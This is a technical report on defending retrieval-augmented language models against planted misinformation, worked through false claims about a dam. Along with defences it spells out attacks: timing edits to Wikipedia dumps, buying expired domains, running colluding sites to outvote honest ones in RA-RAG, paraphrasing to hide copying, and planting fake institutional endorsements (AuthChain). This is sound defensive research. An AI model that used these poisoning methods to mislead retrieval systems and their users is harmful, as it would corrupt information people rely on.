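A curated reference corpus is a collection whose entries people review, such as a government register, an encyclopedia or a drug handbook. It is easier to inspect than a commercial model's training data because a defender can often see who supplied an entry and when it changed.

An attacker can publish any number of web pages about the dam, but cannot easily edit the government's record of it. That record is a good reference if its maintainers don't take their facts from the web and the defender can read it without relying on a poisoned model.

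### The procedure

1. Extract the claim from the retrieved page as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and a value, such as (the dam, year completed, 1971).
2. Normalize it by matching the dam's name to a unique entry and putting dates and units into the corpus's format.
3. Look up the value that the corpus gives for the same subject and relation.
4. Return support if the values match, contradiction if they conflict, and silence if the corpus has no value or the match is uncertain.

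Language models are fairly reliable at extraction. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports problems in only 2.4% of 6,014 triples that a model extracted from evidence gathered for 100 research tasks. The evidence did not directly state 1.48% of the triples, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning. The error rate could be higher on pages an attacker has written to cause extraction errors, for instance by naming two dams in one sentence. As a simple safeguard, a program can check that the extracted year appears verbatim on the page.

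Matching names takes more care because the same dam can have several. The US National Inventory of Dams, a federal register, has separate fields for a dam's official name, other names in common use and former names, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *National Inventory of Dams Data Dictionary* (2021). Every dam must also have an identification number. A lookup should search all three name fields, use the location to separate dams with the same name, and then use the identification number for the rest of the check. If two dams still fit, the lookup should report that the corpus neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

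The retrieved claim and the reference entry must also describe the same relation. The State of Hawaii's *National Inventory of Dams* documentation defines the year completed as the year builders finished the original main structure. A page that gives 1971 could mean the year of a later enlargement, in which case the two years don't conflict.

*Beyond Questions* (2026) uses a similar three-way verdict to measure what language models know. A judge model reads ten passages from Wikipedia and the web and decides whether they entail a triple, contradict it or leave it undetermined. If the passages conflict, the judge must choose "undetermined". This rule is sensible for measurement but risky under attack, because one planted web page could change the verdict from "contradicted" to "undetermined". A defender should get a separate verdict from each corpus and keep the open web out of the check.

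A corpus can also seem to lack evidence for a claim because the search failed to find it. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (2026) describes searching a copy of Wikipedia for sentences that express facts from Freebase, an older database. The search found nothing for many of these facts, but the paper cautions that this reflects the limits of the search and does not show that Wikipedia lacks the evidence.

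Some projects reject any claim that the reference corpus doesn't cover. Researchers built the test set in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) by having a DeepSeek model propose facts, checking each one against Wikidata, and discarding any they couldn't verify. This left 432,562 facts of 39 types. The rule works for a test set, where losing true facts does little harm, but not for a system that answers users' questions.

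### Who can change each corpus

Wikidata is a knowledge graph that stores facts as triples, so a program can look up a value without interpreting prose. But volunteers edit it much as they edit Wikipedia, and the structured format does not make a fact harder to falsify.

| Corpus | Who can change it | Review | Updates | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open knowledge graph, such as Wikidata | Almost anyone | Mostly after publication | Continuous, with periodic bulk copies | Many subjects, but only simple facts |
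| Official register | Agency staff and the bodies that report to them | Usually before release | From daily to every few years | Only the objects and fields it defines |
| Encyclopedia | Almost anyone (Wikipedia) or paid editors (Britannica) | After publication or before it | Continuous or periodic | Many subjects, but few local details |
| Licensed professional reference | Paid editors and invited experts | Before publication | From weekly to once per edition | One field in depth |
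| Frozen snapshot | Nobody, once the copy exists | Whatever the original had | Never | Nothing after the copy date |

More strictly controlled corpora usually cover less. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) notes that curated knowledge bases can cover only what the human-maintained resources behind them contain. A defender will therefore often need a strictly controlled source for a few important kinds of fact and a broader, more exposed one for the rest.

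Bulk copies also lag behind the live site. In autumn 2025, a user reported on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the public task tracker for Wikipedia and its sister projects, that the latest complete Wikidata files were two weeks old because a weekly release had not appeared. This had happened several times in the preceding months. The system should store the date of each copy and return no verdict on claims about later events.

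### The two dam claims in a real register

The Army Corps of Engineers maintains the National Inventory of Dams with data from federal and state regulators, according to FEMA's *National Inventory of Dams* page. The 2018 edition had 91,468 records. *The National Inventory of Dams* (2018), a guide from the journalists' organization IRE, says a dam qualifies if its failure would probably kill someone or cause significant damage. Other dams qualify by size, for example those at least 25 feet high that store more than 15 acre-feet of water. A small farm dam may therefore be missing from the inventory because it doesn't meet the criteria.

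The register is an excellent reference for claim A, the false completion year. An attacker can't change it by publishing web pages, and would have to deceive a regulator or the Corps, or break into their systems. Suppose the reach probability is 0.01, the register gives the right year 90% of the time, and an untouched entry would give 1971 by mistake 1% of the time. By the earlier formula, support multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.9/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01), or about 45, and contradiction divides them by about 10. With a reach probability of 0.1, which might suit an encyclopedia that anyone can edit, support would multiply the odds by only about 8.

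The register also has errors. According to the Data Rescue Project's page *HIFLD Open National Inventory of Dams (NID)*, its compilers gathered the early records from inspections, searches of old files and some aerial images. An "E" after a completion year marks an estimate. If estimated years are right only 60% of the time, a contradiction divides the odds by about 2.5 instead of 10.

Old copies of the register are especially useful for claim A. The 2018 edition predates the March 2025 campaign, so its reach probability is zero, and its age doesn't matter because a completion year doesn't change. The Data Rescue Project downloaded its copy in August 2025, after the campaign began, so the campaign could have reached it. If the 2018 edition gives 1962 and a later one gives 1971, the defender should ask the regulator why the entry changed.

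Claim B, the invented inspection failure of 2026, is much harder to check. The register includes the date of a dam's last inspection, but according to AmeriGEOSS's *National Inventory of Dams (NID)* page, the 2018 edition did not reflect inspections made after regulators supplied its data, between May and November 2018. According to an archived description, *National Inventory of Dams*, the register is updated about every two years with data from the 50 states, Puerto Rico and 18 federal agencies.

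Suppose the latest edition uses data from November 2025 and the attacker dates the inspection to April 2026. The edition is too old to cover that date, so checking it would neither confirm nor contradict the claim.

A later edition might help. If regulators report 80% of inspections in time for the next edition and it still gives a 2023 date, the odds that the story is true drop by up to a factor of five. A new date of April 2026 would confirm that an inspection took place, but not what it found, because an attacker could choose a dam that inspectors had visited that month and invent the result.

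According to the notice on the 2018 edition, users should contact the state or federal regulator for current information, which is the right way to check claim B. A person has to do this, and the answer may take days. Until it arrives, the system has no independent evidence of the failure.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia's bulk copies

Wikipedia covers far more than any register but is less independent. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit its bulk copies, known as dumps. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when the dump process reads the article stays in that copy permanently.

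At the time, Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, started an English dump on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several jobs ran in parallel, and each read its share of the articles in numerical order. The whole process took nearly a day, and its speed barely changed from one dump to the next. An attacker could therefore predict when it would reach a particular article:

predicted time = start of this dump + (time the last dump reached the article − start of the last dump)

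Most predictions were correct to within about 30 minutes. The true times were uncertain by about as much, so Carlini and colleagues assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. After allowing for edits that arrived too late or that volunteers reverted too soon, they estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles with one attempt at each. The 6.5% is a share of articles, although Souly and colleagues cite it as a share of tokens.

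Carlini and colleagues analyzed 35 non-English editions and found that 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of articles that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because smaller editions have more predictable dumps.

The researchers made no edits and worked only from public records. Their estimate leaves out account bans and limits on editing speed, which would lower it, and repeated attempts, which would raise it. It is also based on edits that somebody eventually reverted. If an attacker changes a year from 1962 to 1971 and adds a plausible citation, perhaps nobody will notice for years, and the attacker won't need to time the edit.

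Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness to Wikimedia before publication and suggested two remedies. Wikimedia could read articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a briefly visible edit. Alternatively, it could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before release. Lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

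Wikimedia has since changed the system, mostly for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to drop the mid-month dumps and publish a new kind of export alongside the old one. The new files come from a central table of article revisions, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025). The table updates daily, according to another ticket, Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Check the Wikimedia content history dataset*.

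Monthly dumps give an attacker fewer chances, and the old timing formula probably doesn't work on files that come from a table. But neither change adds a waiting period for review. In the January discussion, a Wikimedia developer wrote that there was no plan to retire the old job that produces the widely used file of current articles. The 2023 attack may therefore still work on that file, though the 6.5% estimate is too old to rely on.

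The new exports also come with SHA-256 checksums, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These can show whether a file has changed since Wikimedia created it, but not whether an article in the file already contained a false edit.

A defender can add the missing delay. One of the new exports contains the full revision history, so a program can ignore recent edits and use the last version that stood unreverted for, say, 30 days. Alternatively, it can require the same year in three consecutive monthly copies. If a timed edit succeeds 6.5% of the time and the attempts are independent, all three succeed about 0.03% of the time (0.065³). Both methods protect against short-lived vandalism but not against a false year that nobody reverts. Wikimedia Phabricator's *MediaWiki content history dataset issues* lists duplicate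 page titles and inconsistent title formats among the table's known faults, so a failed match should again count as no evidence either way.

### Circular sourcing

A corpus can pick up a planted claim even if the attacker never edits the corpus. Suppose a Wikipedia volunteer finds the year 1971 on the attacker's pages, updates the dam's article in good faith and cites one of those pages. A local newspaper copies the year from Wikipedia. Another volunteer then replaces the weak citation with the newspaper article, so Wikipedia cites a reputable source for a year that came from the attacker. This is circular sourcing, in which a reference appears to confirm a claim but only repeats it.

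The same text can then reach language models. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied volunteers who made 125 edits to 115 Wikipedia articles, adding sourced information about animal welfare. The edits were factual and followed Wikipedia's rules, so this was not an attack. But Wikipedia is in nearly every major training dataset, usually with extra weight, so a lasting edit is likely to become training text.

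Brazilek and colleagues compared 36 of the added passages with 36 other passages from the same articles, using a method that estimates which texts most affect a model's predictions. For questions about animal welfare, the added passages filled 68% of the top five places. For other questions about the same subjects, they filled 52%, about what chance would give. In a separate test, the most influential additions tended to contain specific commitments, organizations and years, the same kind of detail as a dam's completion year.

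Brazilek and colleagues also trained a small Llama model further on 118 of the added passages. Its perplexity on animal welfare text improved from 11.9 to 8.4. The abstract describes the test text as held out, but the methods section suggests that the model was tested on the passages it had trained on, so some of the gain may be memorization. The experiments show that such text can influence a model on its topic but, as the researchers acknowledge, not that the edits changed what any released chatbot says.

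A defender should not count Wikipedia and a model trained on it as two separate confirmations. If both give the year as 1971, the model may have learned it from the Wikipedia article.

Automatically built knowledge graphs have this problem more directly. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether an attacker could corrupt graphs built from medical literature by adding machine-written papers. *KEPo* (2026) attacks GraphRAG, a form of RAG that turns the document store into a graph before answering questions. The planted text presents the false claim as a later development of the true fact and links it to genuine entries. For the dam, it might say that a review of old records "corrected" 1962 to 1971. A graph built from the retrieved documents cannot independently check them.

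*GPTKB 2.0* builds its database from a language model's own knowledge. People checked 200 of its triples against web pages and rated 94.5% true and 2.0% false. That is good accuracy for ordinary facts, but a planted claim could enter the database through the model's training data and then pass the check, because the web pages would confirm it. The interface shows how the system derived each fact, which helps people find mistakes but does not add an outside source.

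To rule out circular sourcing, a defender must check when the value entered the corpus and where it came from. If the article listed 1962 from 2009 until April 2025, when it changed to 1971, the older value is the independent one. If the value is new, the defender should follow the citations back to an original record, such as the regulator's file on the dam.

An old citation can also lead to content that an attacker has planted. Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone can buy expired web addresses and replace their content. For $60, they could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets that stored links instead of files. An attacker could do the same with the address of a defunct local history site that Wikipedia cites. It is safer to read a copy of the cited page that an outside crawler stored before the campaign.

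### When the model misreads a clean entry

Suppose the register correctly gives 1962, and the system uses its usual model to check whether this contradicts the claimed year, 1971. If that model learned the false year in training, it may explain the conflict away, perhaps by treating 1962 as the year construction began. Because of this reader problem, the verdict can be wrong even when the corpus is clean.

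The evidence that a poisoned model may misread a correct reference entry is indirect, because it comes from what models stated, not from how they read an entry that contradicted them. The poisoned models that Churina and colleagues trained justified false facts fluently, and they kept giving the false answers even after further poisoning had ruined their ability to write coherent text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing just 1.1% of a model's weights inserted false biomedical facts, while the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. So a good score on a general test doesn't guarantee that a model will read a particular entry correctly.

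However, Zhou and colleagues' undefended models often gave the answer from a single planted document, even though they could answer many of the questions correctly without it. Such models would probably also use a clean register entry most of the time. They are more likely to reject the entry if the prompt tells them to distrust external documents and rely on their own knowledge, as some RAG defenses do, so a defender should leave that instruction out of the prompt for reading a trusted corpus.

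Exact matching avoids the problem for simple values. A program can compare the integers 1962 and 1971 and return "contradiction" without using a model. It can also apply fixed rules, such as returning "silence" for a difference of up to three years if the register marks its year as an estimate. The same approach works for identification numbers, quantities with known units and items from a fixed list.

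Checking a claim against prose requires a model to read the text, preferably one trained on different data from the model that writes the answer. An old checkpoint from before the poisoning campaign would do, as would a small model trained only to judge whether one sentence follows from another. This task requires much less knowledge than recalling a dam's completion year, so a weak old model could do it well even if its answers from memory are unreliable.

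Having a program replace the dam's name with "Dam X" in both the claim and the entry may also help, because it gives the reader less chance to draw on anything it has learned about the dam. The reader should get the whole entry but not the attacker's page. The judge in *Beyond Questions* gets only the first 500 characters of each passage, and a completion year could easily come after that point.

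### Licensing, maintenance and expert review

Data for a basic check can be nearly free. IRE gives away its copy of the 2018 dam register. Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikimedia's commercial service, lets users with free accounts download a new snapshot each month and make up to 50,000 requests for single articles. Heavier use or fresher data may require a paid contract. Wikipedia's license requires attribution, which matters if the system shows users the text it relied on.

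Professional references are more expensive, but licensing may be a bigger obstacle than price. A subscription that lets an engineer read a handbook doesn't necessarily let a company copy it into a database or send passages to a model. The defender should settle these rights before building the check. If the publisher allows only individual lookups, the system can reserve them for high-stakes claims.

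Someone also has to keep the lookups working as formats and schedules change. When Wikimedia stopped its mid-month dumps in January 2026, one user complained that this had broken existing workflows without warning, and a developer agreed that Wikimedia should have announced it first. If a lookup fails unnoticed, the system keeps using old data or returns nothing for every query. A daily test on a few entries with known values would reveal either fault.

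Expert review can cost more than the data. Suppose a service answers 100,000 questions a month, the corpus covers 30% of them, and 2% of those produce a contradiction. Reviewing the resulting 600 cases at 15 minutes each would take 150 hours and, at $80 an hour, cost $12,000 a month. Storing the experts' decisions would lower the bill, because many users ask about the same facts. Sending experts the 70,000 questions the corpus doesn't cover would add 17,500 hours a month, so they can review only a small selection of those.

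## Weighting sources by where they come from

When the system can't find an answer in registers or other curated corpora, as often happens, it has only ordinary web pages to work with. It can give each page a provenance weight, a number that raises or lowers the page's influence according to where it came from. A page from the dam's regulator can then count for more than one from an unknown site.

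Such a weight can express who published a text, how often that publisher has been right, or whether the publisher copied the claim from someone else. These are best kept separate, whereas TriShieldRAG's trust score mixed a source label with other signals. Suppose a newspaper's website gives 1971 as the year the dam was completed. The defender may be certain that the newspaper published the page and know that it gets 95% of such facts right. But if the reporter took the year from the attacker's site, the page does nothing to confirm it.

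### What a signature proves

A publisher can attach a digital signature to a text, computed from the text with a private key that only the publisher should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text, because changing a single character makes the check fail. The certificate behind a secure web address similarly proves that the page came from whoever controls that address and that nobody altered it on the way.

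A signature can establish only who published a text. An attacker can sign the false completion year with his own key, and the signature will be valid. A newspaper can copy the attacker's story in good faith and sign it.

Signatures still matter, because a system needs to know who published a page before it can apply that publisher's record of accuracy. If it relies on the name given on the page, an attacker can add a regulator's name and have the page weighted as if the regulator had published it. Most web pages are unsigned, so a defender will usually have to rely on the address from which its own crawler fetched the page.

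### RA-RAG: scoring sources by a vote

Checking every publisher's record by hand would take far too long. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposed RA-RAG, which automatically estimates each source's reliability from how often sources agree.

1. The system divides the document store by source and puts a set of test questions to each source separately. For each question, it retrieves up to three documents from one source, and the model answers from those alone. A site with ten thousand pages therefore gets one vote, the same as a site with ten.
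2. A second model checks that the documents support the answer and replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know". This removes most answers that the model took from memory. The system then groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. The sources vote on each question. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
4. The system scores each source by how often its answers match the winning ones, turns the scores into new weights, and repeats the vote. It stops when the weights settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

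In symbols, if v_i is the weight of source i and N is the number of sources:

winning answer = the answer u with the largest total of v_i over all sources i that give u

w_i = (questions on which source i gives the winning answer) / (questions on which source i gives any answer)

v_i = N × w_i − 1

With nine sources, a source that matches the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, and one that matches it half the time gets 3.5. A source that matches it less than one-ninth of the time gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

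To answer a user's question, the system goes down the list from the most reliable source and stops once four have given an answer. With 1,000 simulated sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on simulated sources built from three question sets. GPT-4o mini paraphrased correct documents and wrote false ones supporting nine different wrong answers to each question. The hardest test had nine sources, each with documents on 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversarial ones 10% of the time. The system estimated reliability from 200 questions and was tested for accuracy on another 1,400. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions.

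| Adversarial sources among nine | Ordinary RAG | Equal votes | RA-RAG | Vote with the true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 45.8% | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote that used every source's true reliability, even when two honest sources faced seven adversarial ones. The design of the test favored this result, because each adversarial source picked one of the nine wrong answers at random, independently of the others. The false votes were scattered while the honest votes agreed, so agreement was a good sign of truth. Hwang and colleagues did not test a coordinated campaign, in which all seven adversarial sources would give the same false answer, such as 1971.

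The method was also used to estimate the reliability of two politicians and an X account that shares breaking news, with Google News as the source for checking their claims. The estimates were 17.5%, 53.9% and 66.0%, against true values of 16.5%, 60.6% and 73.8%. These results are encouraging, but the politicians' claims came from a fact-checking site, and the news search may have found articles about those same fact-checks. Claims that nobody has checked would probably be harder to assess.

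### Four colluding sources against three honest ones

Suppose seven sites answer ten questions about dams. One attacker runs four of them, which all give the same five true answers and five false ones. The other three sites are honest and get nine questions right each. Each honest site makes its one mistake on a different question, and the attacker's sites answer all three of those questions correctly.

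| | Each colluding site | Each honest site |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are true | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Answers that match the first vote | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Estimated reliability | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| New weight (7w − 1) | 6 | 1.8 |

In the first round, the false answers win 4 to 3 on each of the five falsified questions. In the second, they win 24 to 5.4, and further rounds change nothing. The procedure ends up rating the attacker's sites as perfect and the honest ones as wrong more often than not.

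With three colluding sites and four honest ones, the true answers would have won the first vote, and the re-weighting would have favored the honest sites. Re-weighting amplifies whichever side starts with the majority. This helps against scattered mistakes, but an attacker can cheaply set up new websites to gain that majority.

Another weakness of RA-RAG is that it scores each source against answers that the source's own vote helped decide. A site that covers only questions no other source answers will always match the vote and earn a perfect score. A site reporting an invented dam inspection in 2026 could easily be one of these.

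*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) avoids that weakness by judging each source only on claims taken from other sources' documents. It also credits only agreement beyond chance. For each pair of sources, the method measures how often they take the same position on the same claim and subtracts how often they take the same position on two different claims. Two sites that reject everything agree just as often on different claims as on the same one, so they score zero.

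This worked against a simple form of collusion. When Jiang and colleagues added four sources that contradicted every claim, scoring by majority rewarded those four and ranked a malicious source above truthful ones. The new score gave the four values near zero and ranked the sources correctly.

But the attacker's dam sites don't reject everything. If a longer list of claims had the same proportions as the example and every site supported half of them, the colluding sites would score about 0.20 and the honest ones about 0.03 (calculated). The honest sites would then fall below the cutoff of 0.06 that Jiang and colleagues used. Their guarantees assume that sources do not copy one another, which is not true in a coordinated campaign. The method also costs about $0.07 per question at the prices they used, so it makes more sense for occasional scoring than for every query.

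A simpler way to remove the majority's influence is to score each site against answers from a register instead of the vote. The four colluding sites would then score 50% and the honest ones 90%, no matter how many sites the attacker added.

### Detecting copies

If the system knew that the attacker's four sites shared an origin, it could count them as one source. Database researchers worked on this problem long before RAG. In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) showed how to detect copying between sources using only the answers they gave.

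Two accurate sources will share many true values even if neither copied the other, because each question has only one true answer. But there are many ways to be wrong, so independent sources seldom make the same unusual mistake. Teachers suspect copying for the same reason when two students hand in the same strange wrong answer.

Let ε be the share of values that a source gets wrong on its own, n the number of possible false values, and c the share of values that a copier copies. Then the probability that two sources give the same false value is

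ε²/n if they are independent

cε + (1 − c)ε²/n if one copies the other

Dividing the second by the first gives the factor by which a shared false value multiplies the odds of copying. In one test, Dong and colleagues set ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8. The table shows the factors calculated from these values.

| On one question, the two sources give | Effect on the odds that one copied the other |
|---|---|
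| The same true value | multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | multiplied by about 400 |
| Different values | divided by 5 |

This works only if the mistake is rare. With only five plausible wrong years, a shared wrong year would multiply the odds by about 20.

The system needs the true values to find the copiers and needs to find the copiers to work out the true values, so Dong and colleagues' algorithm alternates between the two. In each round, it estimates the probability P that each pair of sources is linked and multiplies a source's vote by 1 − cP for every linked source already counted. Then it picks the winning values and starts again.

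The algorithm does well on the seven dam sites, even if it begins by treating every shared answer as true. Starting odds are 1 to 4 that any two sites are linked, as in the same test. The colluding sites agree on all ten questions, which raises the probability of a link between any two of them to about 61%. Any two honest sites agree on eight questions and differ on two, which lowers it to about 4%. On a falsified question, the four colluding votes now total 1.9 and the three honest votes total 2.9, so the true answer wins. The algorithm then counts the colluding sites as sharing five false values, which makes a link practically certain, and in the next round their four votes total only 1.25.

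The honest sites' scattered mistakes distinguished them from the copies. Three sites with no mistakes would have agreed on everything and looked like copies too.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on 24,364 real listings from 877 online bookstores, each stating who wrote a computer science book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote got 71% right. Weighting bookstores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, copy detection alone to 83%, and the two together to 87%. But in simulations where most sources were copiers, accuracy weights without copy detection did worse than a plain vote, for the same reason that RA-RAG fails in the dam example.

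A false claim can appear on several sites even if no attacker runs them, because honest publishers often copy each other. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mention the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and the false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, both of which spread from source to source. Newsrooms' long-standing two-source rule addresses this by counting independent sources rather than publications, as *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out.

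Leaving this counting to a language model is risky. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), earlier experiments found that a model can recognize signs that reports share an origin and still fail to use them when it weighs the evidence. An ordinary program can apply the rule more reliably. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that raises its rating of a claim only if the supporting sources differ in author, in the family of language model that wrote them and in the upstream source they drew on. In eight control cases where the rating should not have gone up, such as two reports with the same upstream source, the system never raised it. However, someone has to supply the details of each source's author, model family and upstream source, and an attacker won't disclose them.

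### How planted paraphrases hide the link

Many systems detect copies by comparing wording, which works for a syndicated news story but fails if the attacker has a language model rewrite the page for each site. Dong and colleagues' method compares values instead, so rewritten pages that all give 1971 still match. But their basic version needs exact matches and would treat "1971" and "the early 1970s" as unrelated answers, so the system should first put dates into a common form.

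A bigger problem is that a planted page may share only one claim with the others. If 1971 were known to be false, that one match would be strong evidence of copying, but the system is still checking whether the year is correct. If it provisionally treats the year as true, the match raises the probability of a link only from 20% to 23%.

The attacker can also vary the details around the false claim. Suppose two planted pages disagree about the dam's height, length, cost and builder. Each difference divides the odds of copying by 5, so the four together divide them by 625, which more than cancels the factor of 400 from the shared false year.

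Dong and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of disguise. They simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added falsifiers until a chosen false value won. One falsifier invented its own answers, about half of them wrong, and the others copied from it. The attack needed about 500 falsifiers when the copiers took 80% of their other values from the first falsifier and picked the rest at random, but six when they took only half.

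### A source that is right about everything else

An attacker who wants to change only the completion year of one dam can fill four sites with otherwise accurate facts from public registers. If the test questions don't include that dam, all four sites will have perfect records, whether the system scores them against a vote or a register.

This attack also needed the fewest falsifiers in Dong and colleagues' simulations, only four. The leading falsifier was right about every value except the target, and the others copied 80% of its values. The algorithm therefore estimated that they were highly accurate, which helped the attacker. When the copiers took all their values from the same leader, even 1,000 failed because the copying was easy to detect. Changing five values instead of one took more than 700 falsifiers. Copy detection therefore works fairly well against an attacker who wants to rewrite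 a whole subject, but poorly against one who wants to change a single fact.

A source's average accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much to trust one particular claim. In Dong and colleagues' formula, a source with accuracy A multiplies the odds of the value it gives, relative to any one rival value, by nA/(1 − A). With 80% accuracy and 100 possible false values, the factor is 400. Now suppose the reach probability r, the chance that the attacker controls the source or has planted the claim there, is 0.1. By the earlier formula, the factor is then 0.8/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.002), or about 8. Raising the source's accuracy to 100% would increase this only to 10. A defender should therefore cap the weight of any source according to r, however long its record.

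### Weighting by type of source

Many sites have no record to score. A system can instead give every document a fixed weight according to its type. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on 120 health documents, ten of which were false and written to match the test questions closely. They multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type:

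| Type of source | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Report by an organization | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-written text | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated text | 0.30 |

The retriever first picked the fifteen documents most similar to the question, and the weights determined which five to keep. Over ten questions, the share of kept documents that were relevant (Precision@5) rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share that were planted fell only from 0.32 to 0.28.

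Across ten questions with five documents each, the weights raised the number of relevant documents from 24 to 36 out of 50 but reduced the number of planted ones only from 16 to 14. The number of planted documents fell on four questions, rose on two and did not change on the other four. With so few questions, a change of two documents could easily be chance.

The two measures moved so differently because a document counts as relevant here if it is on the right topic, whether or not it is true. On at least one question, all five documents counted as relevant, yet the table of planted documents shows that at least one of the five was planted on every question. Either some planted documents counted as relevant, or the precision figures come from a run without them. Either way, the rise in precision doesn't show how well the system resists an attack.

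An average of 1.4 of the five documents were still planted, which is also enough to do damage. In Mohanty and colleagues' tests, even one or two planted texts raised attack success.

The experiment was also lenient, because every planted document in the main test was correctly labeled as AI-generated or user-written. In a further test, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave planted documents the labels of more trusted sources and found them harder to suppress. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the weights could bypass the penalty this way. Labeling a planted page as a government page would triple its score, from 0.30 to 0.90 times its similarity. The system must therefore assign the label itself, based on a verified address or signature, and ignore any source type stated in the document.

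Search rank is another signal that is easy to get. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) uses rank or similar information to choose among retrieved documents and proves limits on what an attacker can achieve under certain assumptions. Rank can be trusted only as far as the search engine resists manipulation, and people are already paid to push pages up the results.

### Comments on reputable pages

Systems usually assign one weight to a whole site, but the site's owner doesn't write everything on it. Many pages accept comments from strangers, some without requiring an account. If an attacker posts the false completion year in a comment under a newspaper's story about the dam, a system that labels text by its address will give the comment the newspaper's weight of 0.75 instead of the 0.40 for user-written text.

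A signature that covers the whole page makes this worse, because the newspaper has then signed the comment too. The same can happen with sponsored articles, press releases that a news site publishes unedited, and documents that the public uploads to a government consultation.

The remedy is to weight passages instead of pages. Comment sections usually have recognizable HTML markup, so the system can separate them before it converts the page to plain text, which removes the markup. Each commenter can then count as a source. Hwang and colleagues' RA-RAG framework allows this, since a source can be as small as one social media account. If the system can't tell who wrote a passage, it should use the lowest weight among the possible writers.

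### Documents that claim authority

An attacker can also exploit an institution's reputation just by naming it. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents AuthChain, an attack that needs one planted document per question. Among other things, the document attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date.

To isolate the effect of these claims, the researchers used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents, and showed models a mix of correct and false documents. When half the documents were false, GPT-4o gave the false answer 17.9% of the time, and adding the claimed endorsements raised this to 55.5%. When a quarter were false, the endorsements raised it from 2.5% to 46.1%. These figures count any response that contains the false answer, so they may include a few that mention it only to reject it.

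The complete attack also got past Astute RAG, the defense that compares retrieved text with the model's own knowledge, 11–52% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. A single PoisonedRAG text succeeded 0–33% of the time. None of the models had trained on the false claims, so the planted document overrode knowledge that was still correct. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that models weigh evidence differently depending on its claimed origin, even when nothing in the text authenticates that origin.

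The program that assigns weights should therefore never read a document's account of its origin. If a page says that the regulator has confirmed 1971, the system should weight the page by the site that published it and look for the confirmation on the regulator's own site. *One Shot Dominance* similarly recommends that systems assess where evidence came from instead of relying on the authority a statement cites.

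Weighting sources doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model that writes the answer still reads the text, and a low weight doesn't make a document less persuasive once it is in the prompt. It is safer to get an answer from each source separately, as RA-RAG does, and have a program use the weights to combine the answers.

### Trusted sites that change hands

The system attaches a good record to a web address rather than to the people who earned it. Carlini and colleagues showed that anyone can buy expired addresses cheaply, and the buyer of a respected local history site's address would inherit its weight and its links. Buyers can also obtain valid certificates because they control the address. If a hacker takes over a site or steals its private key, the signatures will still pass the check.

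Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. RA-RAG estimates reliability in advance and updates it from time to time, so a hacked account could publish many false statements before its weight changed. Even with regular updates, the weight may change slowly if the estimate averages over the whole record. Suppose one of nine sources has answered 200 test questions correctly, then changes owner and gets the next 20 wrong. Its estimated reliability is still 91%, and its weight has fallen only from 8 to 7.2. Using just the last 20 answers would bring the estimate to zero, but estimates from so few answers are noisy. Neither method would detect an attacker who changes only one fact.

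A defender can watch for a lapsed registration, a new owner, a new signing key or a sudden change in subject matter. Any of these is a good reason to suspend the site's old weight and treat it as unknown. For claim A, the defender can again use a crawler's copy from before the campaign instead of judging the current site. No earlier copy can help with claim B, so the defender has to judge the site as it is now.

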